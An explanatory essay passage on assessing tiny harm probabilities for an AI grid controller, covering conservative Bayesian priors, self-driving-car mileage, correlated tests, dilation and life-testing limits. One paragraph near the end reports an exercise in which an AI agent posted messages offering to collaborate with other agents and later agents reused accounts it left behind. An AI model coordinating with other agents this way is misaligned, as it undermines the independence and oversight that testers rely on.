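Robust Bayesian analysis, which James Berger helped to develop, measures how much the prior matters. An analyst repeats the calculation for every prior in some collection and reports the lowest and highest results. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that if the gap between the two is small enough, the analyst can tolerate some ignorance about the prior. For the grid, the results range from 1.1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. The regulator's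 limit lies within that range, so the conclusion isn't robust. After one blackout, the results would range only from 0.9 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

The collection can also include every prior close to a favoured one. Suppose the analyst with the Beta(0.001, 1) prior gives it 99 per cent of the weight and lets the remaining 1 per cent take any form. After 1,000 years without harm, her highest harm probability is about 4.7 in a million, so her controller fails the safety test. That probability is still far below the 1 per cent weight she left open, because the clean record makes very high harm rates improbable.

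*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses the same mathematics for a narrower purpose, which Salako and Muhammad describe as checking whether even the worst posterior figure is acceptable. Bishop and colleagues introduced the approach in 2011, and their formula for turning a confidence level into an average was an early example.

An assessor who uses the method starts with only the prior beliefs she can defend. Suppose she says only that she is 90 per cent confident the controller meets an engineering target of 1 harm in 10 million system-years. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The controller then runs for n system-years without a blackout, and she asks how confident she can be that its harm rate is within the regulator's limit of 1 in 1 million system-years.

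To find the least favourable prior, she puts the whole 90 per cent exactly on the target, because among the rates that meet the target this one makes a clean record least probable. She puts the other 10 per cent just above the regulator's limit, because among the rates that break the limit a clean record is most probable there. Bayes' rule then gives her confidence as

0.9 × (1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ]

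where ε is the target and p is the limit. After 1,000 harm-free system-years, her confidence has risen from 90 per cent to 90.01 per cent. She would need about 830,000 harm-free system-years to reach 95 per cent. The rule of three asks for 3 million.

The two-point prior matters because the assessor has no evidence that rules it out, even though nobody believes that the harm rate is one of exactly two numbers. To get a better figure, she has to find evidence for another belief, and stating that belief will exclude some of the bad priors.

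### Miles on the road

In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used the rule of three to calculate that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as those drivers.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) recalculates this for a company that aims to build a car 100 times safer than a human driver. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident before the road test that the company has succeeded needs 69 million fatality-free miles. One who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. These figures aren't directly comparable with RAND's, because RAND's 95 per cent is an error rate and the assessor's is a posterior probability.

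By the same formula, the assessor needs about as many miles as RAND calculated if her prior confidence is 50 per cent. If it is 95 per cent, she needs none, because she already believes what the test was meant to show. Raising her prior confidence in the design from 90 to 95 per cent therefore reduces the driving required by 69 million miles.

The prior also limits what the assessor can learn. However far the car drives without a fatality, she can never claim that it is safer than the company's target, because she has not specified how her 90 per cent is spread over the rates below it.

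The conservative method requires far more driving once the cars have caused deaths. Zhao and colleagues suppose that there have been 43 fatalities and that the company wants to show a fatality rate 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, uniform and Jeffreys priors require a little over 6 billion, and the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90 per cent prior confidence. They argue that the difference serves public safety, because the other priors contain optimistic assumptions that nobody chose deliberately.

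In their longer 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues ask how much of a car's record carries over when the company updates the car. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If she is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. If she is 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed from scratch. She has strong direct evidence about the old version, but only a comparison with it to judge the new one. A grid operator who updates a controller every eighteen months would face the same problem with each update.

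### Cautious about the wrong thing

Zhao and colleagues' warning about misplaced caution also applies to priors, because an assessor who reuses the worst prior for one question on a different question loses the guarantee.

The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the controller meets its target of 1 in 10 million, and she has seen 1,000 harm-free system-years. If she wants to know how sure she can be that the rate is within the limit, the most pessimistic prior puts the remaining 10 per cent just above the limit of one in a million. For the predictive probability of harm, the most pessimistic prior puts it at a rate of about 1 in 960, because a controller with that rate would do much more harm and would still have had a 35 per cent chance of completing the trial without any.

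| What she wants to know | With the prior that is worst for confidence | With the prior that is worst for the average |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the harm rate is within the limit | 90% | 96% |
| Predictive harm probability | 1.9 in 10 million | 4 in 100,000 |

The correct worst cases are 90 per cent confidence and an average of 4 in 100,000. Someone who mixes up the priors would report 96 per cent confidence, which would pass a 95 per cent requirement, or an average about 200 times too low, which would meet the regulator's limit. A developer who offers a "worst-case prior" therefore has to say which figure it is the worst case for.

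An assessor can also state several beliefs instead of one. Salako and Muhammad tested how much the unstated part of a prior matters. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, 4,602 successful tests of a piece of safety software are enough to give 99 per cent confidence that it will handle the next 46 demands. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the least favourable distribution within each range. The required number of tests rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries. In the original calculation, the detailed shape of the prior, which analysts usually choose for convenience, had therefore replaced about nine tenths of the testing. With more and narrower ranges, the result approaches that of the full uniform prior.

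### Doubts about the record

A worst case over priors still depends on the model's other assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, by Salako and Zhao (2022), drops the assumption that tests are independent. Its model has two unknowns, the probability of failure and the probability that a failure follows a failure. If the tests are perfectly correlated, every test repeats the result of the first, so 100,000 successes provide no more evidence than one.

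Under their formula, more successful tests can lower an assessor's worst-case confidence in a safety claim. Suppose she is 75 per cent confident that some safety software fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and she wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. She also assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the tests being positively correlated. Her worst-case confidence in the claim is 99.6 per cent after 100,000 successes but 3 per cent after a million.

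Software that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing the longer run of a million tests if the tests are independent. Bad software whose test results are perfectly correlated passes them all nearly every time. The million successes are therefore evidence for an explanation that the assessor had almost dismissed, such as a test generator that produced only easy cases. A few failures early in the run would help her by ruling out perfect correlation, since perfectly correlated tests either all pass or all fail.

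Small doubts about independence matter even with far fewer than a million tests. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 clean tests support a 99 per cent limit of 4.7 in 100,000 if the assessor is certain the tests are independent. With a doubt of 0.35 per cent, the limit rises to 1 in 10. In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they give the assessor a complete prior for the failure rate and conclude that assuming independence can still make her extremely optimistic.

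Missing details in the record can do similar harm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Logs often give only the total number of failures. If there were none, the lack of detail makes no difference. But after one failure, an assessor who knows which type it was may need about 1,000 times as many further failure-free decisions to regain her confidence as an assessor who doesn't know.

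She may even be unable to restore it. Suppose she has assumed only that the total failure rate can't be below some tiny minimum. Then, for all she knows, every sufficiently reliable monitor might make just one type of error. If this monitor makes the other type, she has to allow that it isn't one of the reliable ones, however many successes follow. She avoids this problem if she has evidence that even the best monitors make both types of error at least occasionally.

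An assessor who doesn't know the type can get a more favourable answer than one who does, even though both take the worst case, because each worst case covers only the data and the model that went into it. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who doesn't know the types work through every possible combination and report the lowest confidence.

### The probability of having no fault

Correlated tests can't destroy confidence in this way if the software may have no faults, because fault-free software would also pass a million tests every time. Salako and Zhao give the example of a nuclear protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70 per cent confident that it is fault-free. Passed tests then keep raising her confidence, but only up to a limit, because she can't tell fault-free software from badly chosen tests.

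Engineers call this a *probability of perfection*, and it can greatly reduce the evidence needed for a low bound. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the grid controller can't cause a blackout, and makes no assumption about how the other 10 per cent is spread over possible blackout rates. If the years are independent, her highest predictive harm probability after n harm-free system-years is about 0.039/n. She needs about 39,000 harm-free system-years to get below one in a million, compared with a million under a uniform prior. If she is 99.73 per cent confident of perfection, she needs only 1,000.

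The belief that a controller may be perfect also limits the computed risk over long periods. A controller with a harm rate of one in a million will almost certainly cause a blackout if enough copies run for long enough. But if the controller has a 0.9 probability of being perfect, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it never causes one, however many copies run.

But it is hard to know that a system is perfect. Zhao and colleagues note that even a long history of successful verification couldn't distinguish systems with no design faults from those whose faults very rarely cause failures. Salako and Zhao don't think anyone can expect perfection from self-driving software, which relies on machine learning for a complicated task. A simple device that stops the car, or disconnects the grid controller, is a better candidate for perfection because engineers can verify it by conventional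 means.

The engineers' prior weight of 0.99 on Theory A is a more modest claim, that the safeguards are free of one particular fault.

### Letting simplicity choose

A developer might prefer to set the prior with a formula instead of anyone's opinion. Bengio's 2⁻ᴸ prior, which halves a theory's weight with each extra bit of description, follows an idea that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Solomonoff measured a theory's length by the shortest computer program that generates its predictions, so the developer can't understate the length of a theory she likes. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, even over an infinite list of theories.

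But she can choose the programming language. Suppose that in one language components are independent unless the program links them, and that describing the shared fault takes ten extra bits. Theory B then starts with 1/1,024 of Theory A's weight, and after the tests the predictive harm probability is about 6 in 100 million. In another language, components share causes unless the program separates them, and separating the safeguards takes ten extra bits. Theory B then starts with 1,024 times Theory A's weight, and after the same tests the harm probability is about 1 in 1,000.

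The disagreement has a mathematical limit. Any program in one language will run in the other if a translator precedes it, so a theory's lengths in the two languages can't differ by more than the length of the translator. With enough data, the choice of language stops mattering. But each bit in favour of Theory B takes about 690 harm-free system-years to overcome, and a translator between real programming languages can be thousands of bits long.

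Simplicity may also be the wrong preference for a harm bound. In most natural languages for describing equipment, two separate safeguards are simpler than two with a hidden connection, so a simplicity prior favours the theory that leaves out the danger. A grid has countless conceivable hidden connections, and some rule has to stop them from taking up all the weight. This is a good reason to give long theories less weight, but it doesn't determine the weight to within a factor of ten, as the grid example requires.

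### Engineering knowledge or assumed conclusion

The argument for informative priors is that engineers know things about a system before it runs. They have analysed the design and seen how similar equipment behaved, and an assessor who relies on the rule of three discards all of that knowledge. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on what fraction of similar systems that passed similar verification turned out to be free of safety faults. They would then reduce that figure somewhat, in case the records are unreliable.

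Where such records are missing, experts can supply a figure. Salako and Muhammad describe interviews in which experts say how surprised they would be by various kinds of failure. NUREG-1150, a large American study of nuclear risk, used a formal procedure of this sort to obtain probability distributions from experts. The procedure makes their judgement open to inspection and less prone to bias, but it doesn't uncover an existing correct prior.

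The opposing argument is that no feasible test can come close to confirming a limit of one in a million, so nearly all the support for it has to come from the prior. The assessor who was 95 per cent confident in the self-driving car had assumed the conclusion, and the one who was 90 per cent confident had come close to assuming it. Zhao and colleagues concede much of this, writing in 2019 that how to support priors strong enough for the safety people want from such cars "remains an unsolved problem".

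Both sides can work backwards from the limit to find which priors satisfy it. In the grid example, the controller meets the limit if an assessor's prior weight on the shared fault was below about 2 per cent, and fails otherwise. The two sides therefore need to settle whether more than one in fifty comparable designs has such a fault. If engineers inspected 150 comparable designs and found none with the fault, the rule of three would put the share below 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That would be a large job, but far smaller than collecting 3 million years of harmless operation.

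They would still have to agree on which designs are comparable, and the inspections would have to be good enough to find a hidden fault. A learned controller with no real predecessors may have no comparable designs, in which case its developer's 2 per cent is only an opinion.

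## When new evidence widens the bound

A regulator who can't settle an argument about priors can ask for more evidence. She can expect it to help, or at worst make no difference, if she works with a single probability. But with a credal set, one observation can widen her range of probabilities whatever its result, an effect called *dilation*.

Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, repeat the standard example. Somebody tosses a fair coin twice, but the first toss may influence the second in some unknown way. Each toss has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads. The probability r that both land heads could be anything from 0, if the second toss always differs from the first, to 1/2, if it always matches. The probability of heads on the second toss is then

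r / (1/2) = 2r after heads, and (1/2 − r) / (1/2) = 1 − 2r after tails

As r goes from 0 to 1/2, both expressions cover everything between 0 and 1. Before the first toss, an observer gives heads on the second a probability of 1/2. Afterwards she can't narrow it down at all, and she knew in advance that this would happen. (In the satellite case, by contrast, poor data lowered a single precise probability.)

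### A monitor that costs a controller its certificate

Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of harm next year is exactly one in a million, so the grid controller just meets the limit. The developer then adds a monitor that examines the controller and reports either "harm" or "no harm" for that year. The monitor's accuracy, q, is the probability that its report is right, and it is the same whether or not harm is coming. Nobody has tested the monitor, and the engineers will say only that q lies between 1 and 99 per cent. It could be as low as 1 per cent if, for example, the monitor was wired backwards.

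By Bayes' rule, a "harm" report multiplies the odds of harm by q/(1 − q), and a "no harm" report multiplies them by (1 − q)/q. Over the permitted accuracies, both factors range from 1/99 to 99. After either report, the lowest and highest probabilities of harm are therefore

1/1,000,000 × 1/99 ≈ 1 in 100 million

1/1,000,000 × 99 ≈ 1 in 10,000

The upper probability is now about a hundred times the limit. The controller loses its certificate even if the monitor reports "no harm", so the developer would have been better off without the monitor.

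The figure of 1 in 10,000 after "no harm" assumes that the monitor is right 1 per cent of the time, while the same figure after "harm" assumes that it is right 99 per cent of the time. The monitor has only one accuracy, so at most one of these figures can be correct. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, found the same pattern in a well-known puzzle about prisoners, and they warn against treating the two results as if they could vary independently within their ranges. If the monitor's accuracy is 99 per cent, the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 after "harm" and 1 in 100 million after "no harm". For any accuracy, the average of the two probabilities, weighted by how often each report occurs, is still one in a million.

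### A link whose direction nobody knows

According to a 1993 result by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, as restated by Gong and Meng, dilation can happen only if at least one distribution in the set of probabilities makes the event and the observation independent. Here, that is the distribution in which the monitor is right half the time, so its reports carry no information.

That condition isn't sufficient. If the event starts with a precise probability and the observation has two possible results, dilation also requires that a "harm" report make harm more probable under some distributions and less probable under others. The report raises the probability of harm if its accuracy is above 50 per cent and lowers it if its accuracy is below 50 per cent.

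The engineers can therefore prevent dilation without learning the exact accuracy. If they can show that the accuracy is at least 60 per cent, a "no harm" report puts the probability of harm between 1 in 100 million and about 7 in 10 million, and the controller keeps its certificate. A "harm" report puts it between 1.5 in a million and 1 in 10,000, which is a real warning.

Philosophers disagree about whether dilation discredits credal sets. In 2010 Roger White described a game played by someone who knows whether a claim is true. He writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and hides which side is heads. You have no idea whether the claim is true, so your probability for it runs from 0 to 1. He tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true,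 so both must have the same probability, and your probability of heads widens from 1/2 to the whole range. It would also have widened if the denial had landed facing up. White thought this absurd, because you know the coin is fair, and he took it as a refutation of imprecise credence.

James Joyce replied, also in 2010, that you have learned something relevant, because the result of the toss now depends on a claim you know nothing about. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, say that the most sensational examples are ambiguous about whether the two events are independent. If they are independent in every distribution in the set, conditioning on one doesn't change the probability of the other in any of them, so the range can't widen. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that some of Pedersen and Wheeler's more general results are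 false, but the point about independence doesn't depend on those results. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum argued in 2015 that learning an "if and only if" statement produces surprising results with precise probabilities too.

The defenders seem right about the monitor. Someone who gets a "no harm" report from a device that may be wired backwards doesn't know which way to revise her opinion, and the wide interval expresses that. Gong and Meng think what she should do with the interval depends on what it means. If it estimates some true probability, a procedure that is sure to widen it is counterproductive. If its ends are betting prices, a wider interval only means that she declines more bets. A regulator can't abstain in this way, because declining to license the controller is itself a decision with drawbacks.

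### Paying not to look

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never hurts someone who maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, call the resulting advice Good's Principle. It says to delay a final decision if you can first learn the outcome of a relevant experiment at no cost. The proof compares the expected utility of choosing after each result with that of choosing now:

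Σ P(result) × max E(utility | result) ≥ max Σ P(result) × E(utility | result)

Each maximum is over the available options. The left side can't be smaller than the right, because someone who sees the result can still choose the option she would have chosen without it.

Suppose again that the controller saves £12,000 a year and a blackout costs £2 billion. Without the monitor, licensing is worth £12,000 − £2,000 = £10,000. If the regulator knows the monitor is 99 per cent accurate, she can choose to license the controller only if the monitor reports "no harm". That policy is worth about £11,860, which is £1,860 more than licensing without the monitor.

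Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with Good's result. Suppose the regulator knows only that the monitor's accuracy is between 1 and 99 per cent, and chooses by the worst case after seeing its report. Whatever the report says, she refuses the licence, because the worst-case expected loss from a blackout is about £198,000, far more than the controller saves. Seeing the report reduces her gain from £10,000 to zero, so she should be willing to pay up to £10,000 to avoid seeing it.

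The regulator could also see the report and disregard it. Caprio and Seidenfeld discuss "intentional forgetting", which restores the probabilities held before an experiment. The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, which here would be the original one in a million. Pedersen and Wheeler note that his approach conflicts with Bayesian updating. Kyburg's approach would also make the regulator disregard the monitor when its warning is correct.

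A better remedy is to choose a policy before the monitor reports and judge that policy by its worst case.

| Policy | Yearly value if accuracy is 1% | Yearly value if accuracy is 99% | Highest probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the controller after either report | £10,000 | £10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Run it only after "no harm" | −£1,860 | £11,860 | 0.99 in a million |
| Never run it | £0 | £0 | 0 |

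Both policies that run the controller meet the limit, so the developer no longer loses its certificate by adding the monitor. The regulator would run the controller after either report, which guarantees £10,000. She would switch to acting on the reports only if she knew the accuracy was above about 86 per cent.

The policy is hard to keep to. If the monitor reports "harm", the regulator's updated range reaches 1 in 10,000, and she has to leave the controller running anyway. If a blackout follows, she will have to explain why she ignored the warning.

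### Changing the updating rule

The calculations so far have applied Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the set, a method called the *generalised Bayes rule*. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore two ways to avoid dilation: changing the updating rule and restricting which credal sets count as reasonable.

Arthur Dempster's rule calculates the new upper probability of harm as

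highest P(harm and report) / highest P(report)

where the two highest values may come from different distributions. The *geometric rule* calculates the new lower probability by dividing the lowest P(harm and report) by the lowest P(report).

Gong and Meng compare the rules on the prisoner puzzle. One of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, has been picked at random for parole. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If A has parole, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how he would choose. If d is the probability that he would name B in that case, A's chance of parole is now d/(1 + d), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

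| Rule | A's chance of parole, initially 1/3, after either name | Probability of harm, initially 1 in a million, after either report |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | 0 to 1/2 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Dempster's | Exactly 1/2 | 1 in 100 million to about 1 in a million |
| Geometric | Exactly 0 | About 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 |

The last column applies the formulas to the monitor, although Gong and Meng extend Dempster's rule and the geometric rule only to a restricted class of sets that excludes the monitor's. The column still shows how much the choice of rule matters, since Dempster's rule leaves the upper probability practically unchanged while the geometric rule raises it a hundredfold.

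Dempster's rule raises A's probability of parole whichever name the guard gives. Suppose a friend of A's follows this rule and sells a ticket for 35p that pays £1 if A gets parole. Once the guard has named someone, the friend values the ticket at 50p and buys it back for 49p, losing 14p whoever was named. A rule produces a *sure loss* like this when every possible result moves the whole range of probabilities in the same direction. The geometric rule also produces one, because it lowers A's probability to zero whatever the guard says.

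Dempster's rule can also cause *contraction*, in which the range narrows whatever the new evidence turns out to be. In another of Gong and Meng's examples, nobody knows anything about whether a boxer will beat a wrestler, so the boxer's probability of winning runs from 0 to 1. Somebody also tosses a fair coin, and a witness reveals whether the two results match (heads and a boxer win, or tails and a wrestler win). Under Dempster's rule, the boxer's probability becomes exactly 1/2 whether or not they match. If a harm bound behaved like this, a developer could order a test and claim the narrower range without reading the result.

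The generalised Bayes rule never causes contraction or a sure loss, but Gong and Meng show that its intervals are always at least as wide as those from Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. They also prove that when an observation with two possible results dilates the interval for an event under the geometric rule, it contracts that interval under Dempster's rule, and vice versa. Two regulators using these different rules could therefore disagree about whether the same test had reduced their uncertainty.

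A decision can be clear even when the interval is wide. Suppose A can swap fates with C after the guard names B. Under the generalised Bayes rule, A's chance of survival is at most 1/2 and C's is at least 1/2, so swapping can't lower A's chance. This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should switch doors.

People can also narrow a range without any test. Caprio and Seidenfeld discuss a model by Morris DeGroot in which each member of a group repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. Under fairly mild conditions, the group reaches agreement. The assessors in the grid example could reduce their range of weights on the shared fault to a single number this way without learning anything more about the safeguards.

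### Weighting or discarding accuracies

Some of the monitor's possible accuracies may deserve more weight than others. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, propose credal sets about credal sets, so that a person can have imprecise confidence in each distribution, imprecise confidence in those confidences, and so on. In their coin example, the second-order probabilities still dilate, but fewer of them lie at the extremes. They conjecture that at higher and higher orders almost all the confidences converge on a uniform distribution, which would effectively remove dilation. They haven't proved this, but their simulations support it.

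If the engineers give equal weight to every accuracy from 1 to 99 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, and either report leaves the probability of harm at one in a million. Dilation disappears because the engineers treat the monitor's report as uninformative. If they favour higher accuracies, so that the average is 90 per cent, a "no harm" report lowers the probability to about 1 in 9 million and a "harm" report raises it to about 9 in a million. These answers are useful, but they come from a single prior over accuracies, which the credal set was meant to avoid.

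The engineers could instead discard accuracies that fit the data badly. A monitor that is right 1 per cent of the time would report "harm" in about 99 out of 100 harmless years, so a "no harm" report is evidence against that accuracy. Suppose they discard any accuracy that makes the report less than a tenth as probable as the best-fitting accuracy does. After a "no harm" report, they keep only accuracies above about 10 per cent. The upper probability of harm falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 9 in a million, but the controller still fails.

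A test record helps much more. If the monitor was right in 950 of 1,000 test cases, the same cut-off keeps only accuracies between about 93 and 96 per cent. A "no harm" report then implies a harm probability of at most about 7 in 100 million. But the cut-off might discard the true accuracy, so the bound now has an error rate, as does the bound from Bengio and colleagues' plausible set.

Such a record needs examples of real harm, which are scarce. Testing on harmless cases alone can establish only how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose it does so 5 per cent of the time, while its chance of detecting real harm could still be anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent. After a "no harm" report, the upper probability of harm is

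1/1,000,000 × 0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.04 in a million

which is 4 per cent above the limit instead of a hundred times above it. Most of the damage in the original example therefore comes from not knowing the false-alarm rate, which engineers could estimate from a few hundred harmless cases.

### Sets that never narrow

More data don't always eliminate dilation. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that it also occurs asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* points out that the measure of uncertainty relevant to dilation differs from the one used in theorems showing that people's opinions merge as evidence accumulates. Bayesians often cite those theorems to answer worries about priors.

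A credal set can also fail to respond to evidence at all, which is called *belief inertia*. Hibshman and Weninger give the example of an urn of 100 red, blue and yellow balls in unknown proportions. The credal set has one distribution for each possible mixture. Somebody draws a red ball and puts it back. Each distribution treats the draws as independent, so none makes red more probable on the second draw. The observer can discard the mixtures with no red balls, but further red draws change nothing else. Someone who started with equal weights on all the mixtures would have raised the probability of red from a third to about a half after the first draw.

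The monitor has the same problem if each distribution in the set fixes an accuracy. After 1,000 tests, the distribution with an accuracy of 1 per cent still gives the monitor an accuracy of 1 per cent on the next test. The generalised Bayes rule keeps that distribution in the set however badly it predicted the earlier results. The engineers learn from the tests only if they weight the accuracies or discard some of them.

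Gong and Meng prove that a range from 0 to 1 does not narrow under the generalised Bayes rule or the geometric rule, as long as the evidence has a lower probability above zero. Dempster's rule can narrow it, but using that rule risks sure loss. Peter Walley regarded this failure to narrow, called inertia, as the natural consequence of starting in complete ignorance. The philosopher Susanna Rinard has argued that complete imprecision isn't a possible state of mind.

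A regulator who wants to be fair to everyone could accidentally cause inertia by allowing every beta prior for the controller's harm rate, with no limit on the imaginary counts of blackouts *a* and harmless years *b*. For any number *n* of real harm-free years, some prior in the set has an *a* so much larger than *b* + *n* that the predictive harm probability, *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*), is close to 1. The upper probability of harm therefore stays at 1, even after three million years without harm.

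Walley's solution was to fix the total size of the imaginary record, a + b = s, and let a vary between 0 and s. The predictive harm probability still starts anywhere between 0 and 1, but after n harm-free years its upper bound is s/(s + n). This doesn't contradict Gong and Meng's theorem, because some priors in the set make a harm-free record almost impossible. The regulator still has to choose s, which determines how quickly she learns. With s = 1, the controller needs 999,999 harm-free system-years to meet the limit, and with s = 2 it needs almost two million.

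## Whether a tiny harm probability can be tested against reality

Suppose the regulator licenses the grid controller under a bound of one in a million per year, and the controller causes a blackout in its first year. The developer can correctly reply that one-in-a-million events do happen. If the controller instead runs for forty years without a blackout, a critic can correctly reply that a controller with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 per year would have had a 96 per cent chance of doing the same. No record of blackouts and harmless years contradicts a probability between 0 and 1, so testing the bound requires a rule for when to reject it.

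### When an improbable event refutes a bound

According to *Cournot's principle*, an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is very small. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot discussed such a rule in 1843. For example, a heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but nobody expects to see it. Émile Borel later suggested that people can neglect probabilities below about one in a million in everyday life.

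On this principle, the bound implies that the controller will not cause a blackout next year, and such a blackout would refute it. This makes the bound testable, but the test cannot distinguish it from a bound of 1 in 100 million, which leads to the same prediction.

Someone has to specify the event in advance because improbable things happen all the time. Any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, and one of those sequences has to occur. Gillies addressed this problem with a falsifying rule published in 1971. To refute a hypothesis, a result must belong to a group of results with a small total probability, commonly 5 per cent or less, and each result in the group must be much less probable than the most probable result. If we count heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of 20 heads is about one in a million and the probability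 of 10 is 18 per cent, so 20 heads refutes the claim that the coin is fair. An ordinary mixed sequence doesn't refute it, because every other sequence is just as improbable.

Under Gillies's rule, a blackout in a single controller's first year refutes the bound. For a fleet, whether a blackout refutes the bound depends on the rule's threshold. If the harm rate is exactly one in a million per system-year, a fleet has a 3 per cent chance of causing at least one blackout in 30,000 system-years, so a blackout in that period refutes the bound at a threshold of 5 per cent but not at 1 per cent.

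The rule will sometimes reject a correct bound. If regulators licensed a million controllers that all exactly met the limit, they should expect about one blackout a year, and an honest developer would lose its certificate. A Bayesian would add that an improbable event counts against a theory only if the event is more probable under a credible rival theory. People don't conclude that a lottery is fixed whenever somebody wins it. In the grid example, Theory B is a credible rival. After a blackout, the engineers would give Theory B nearly all their weight, but they could still maintain that 5.1 in 10 million had been a reasonable degree of belief beforehand.

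### Thirty thousand harmless years against one blackout

Comparing the bound with a specific rival shows how much evidence a test needs. Suppose the developer claims a harm rate of one in a million and a critic claims 1 in 10,000. After n harm-free system-years, the record favours the developer by a factor of

[(1 − 1/1,000,000) / (1 − 1/10,000)]ⁿ ≈ e^(0.000099 × n)

This reaches 20 when n is about 30,000. A single blackout is a hundred times as probable at the critic's rate, so it favours the critic by 100 to 1. If one blackout happens during the trial, the developer needs about 77,000 system-years in total to reach odds of 20 to 1.

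The closer the rival figure is to the bound, the longer the test takes.

| Critic's harm rate | Harm-free system-years that favour one in a million by 20 to 1 | How strongly one blackout favours the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 to 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 330,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 in a million | 3 million | 2 to 1 |

After 30,000 years without harm, the developer has good evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year but almost none against 1 in 100,000, which is still ten times the limit.

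### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand trials

A fleet of 1,000 copies would accumulate 30,000 system-years in thirty years. But the copies would share the same thirty years of weather, so even if they would all fail in a rare heatwave, the record might well contain no blackouts.

Copies of one AI model also share their weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. An input that misleads one copy is therefore likely to mislead the others, and an update can give all of them the same new fault on the same day.

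Using different designs helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that even programs written independently tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose conditions are difficult in 1 per cent of cases, and each of the grid's two safeguards fails only in those cases, 1 per cent of the time and independently of the other. Each safeguard then fails 1 time in 10,000 overall, as Theory A assumes. But both fail 1 time in a million, a hundred times as often as Theory A predicts, even though they have no part in common.

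AI agents can also influence each other. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise with many separate agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not statistically independent.

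### The limits of life-testing

Aircraft engineers met the same problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight had to be one in a billion. That is about one failure in 1.14 million years of running, which is very close to the grid regulator's limit. Testers running one copy would wait that long on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that a test which stops at the first failure has a large risk of reaching the wrong verdict, and that cost rarely allowed more than ten copies.

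Developers usually repair software when it fails, so one could hope to predict its future reliability from how much past repairs have improved it. Butler and Finelli tried this with an experimental program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

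Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving faults that are both harder to find and less worth removing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini think only running the program for a long time afterwards can give confidence that it hasn't.

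They also considered a system that has run for some time without failing. An observer who starts with no useful prior knowledge should give it a 50:50 chance of running for the same time again, so she would have to see a million harmless years before giving even odds of a million more. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants to conclude that the median time to the first failure is a million hours, must essentially believe that figure before she starts testing.

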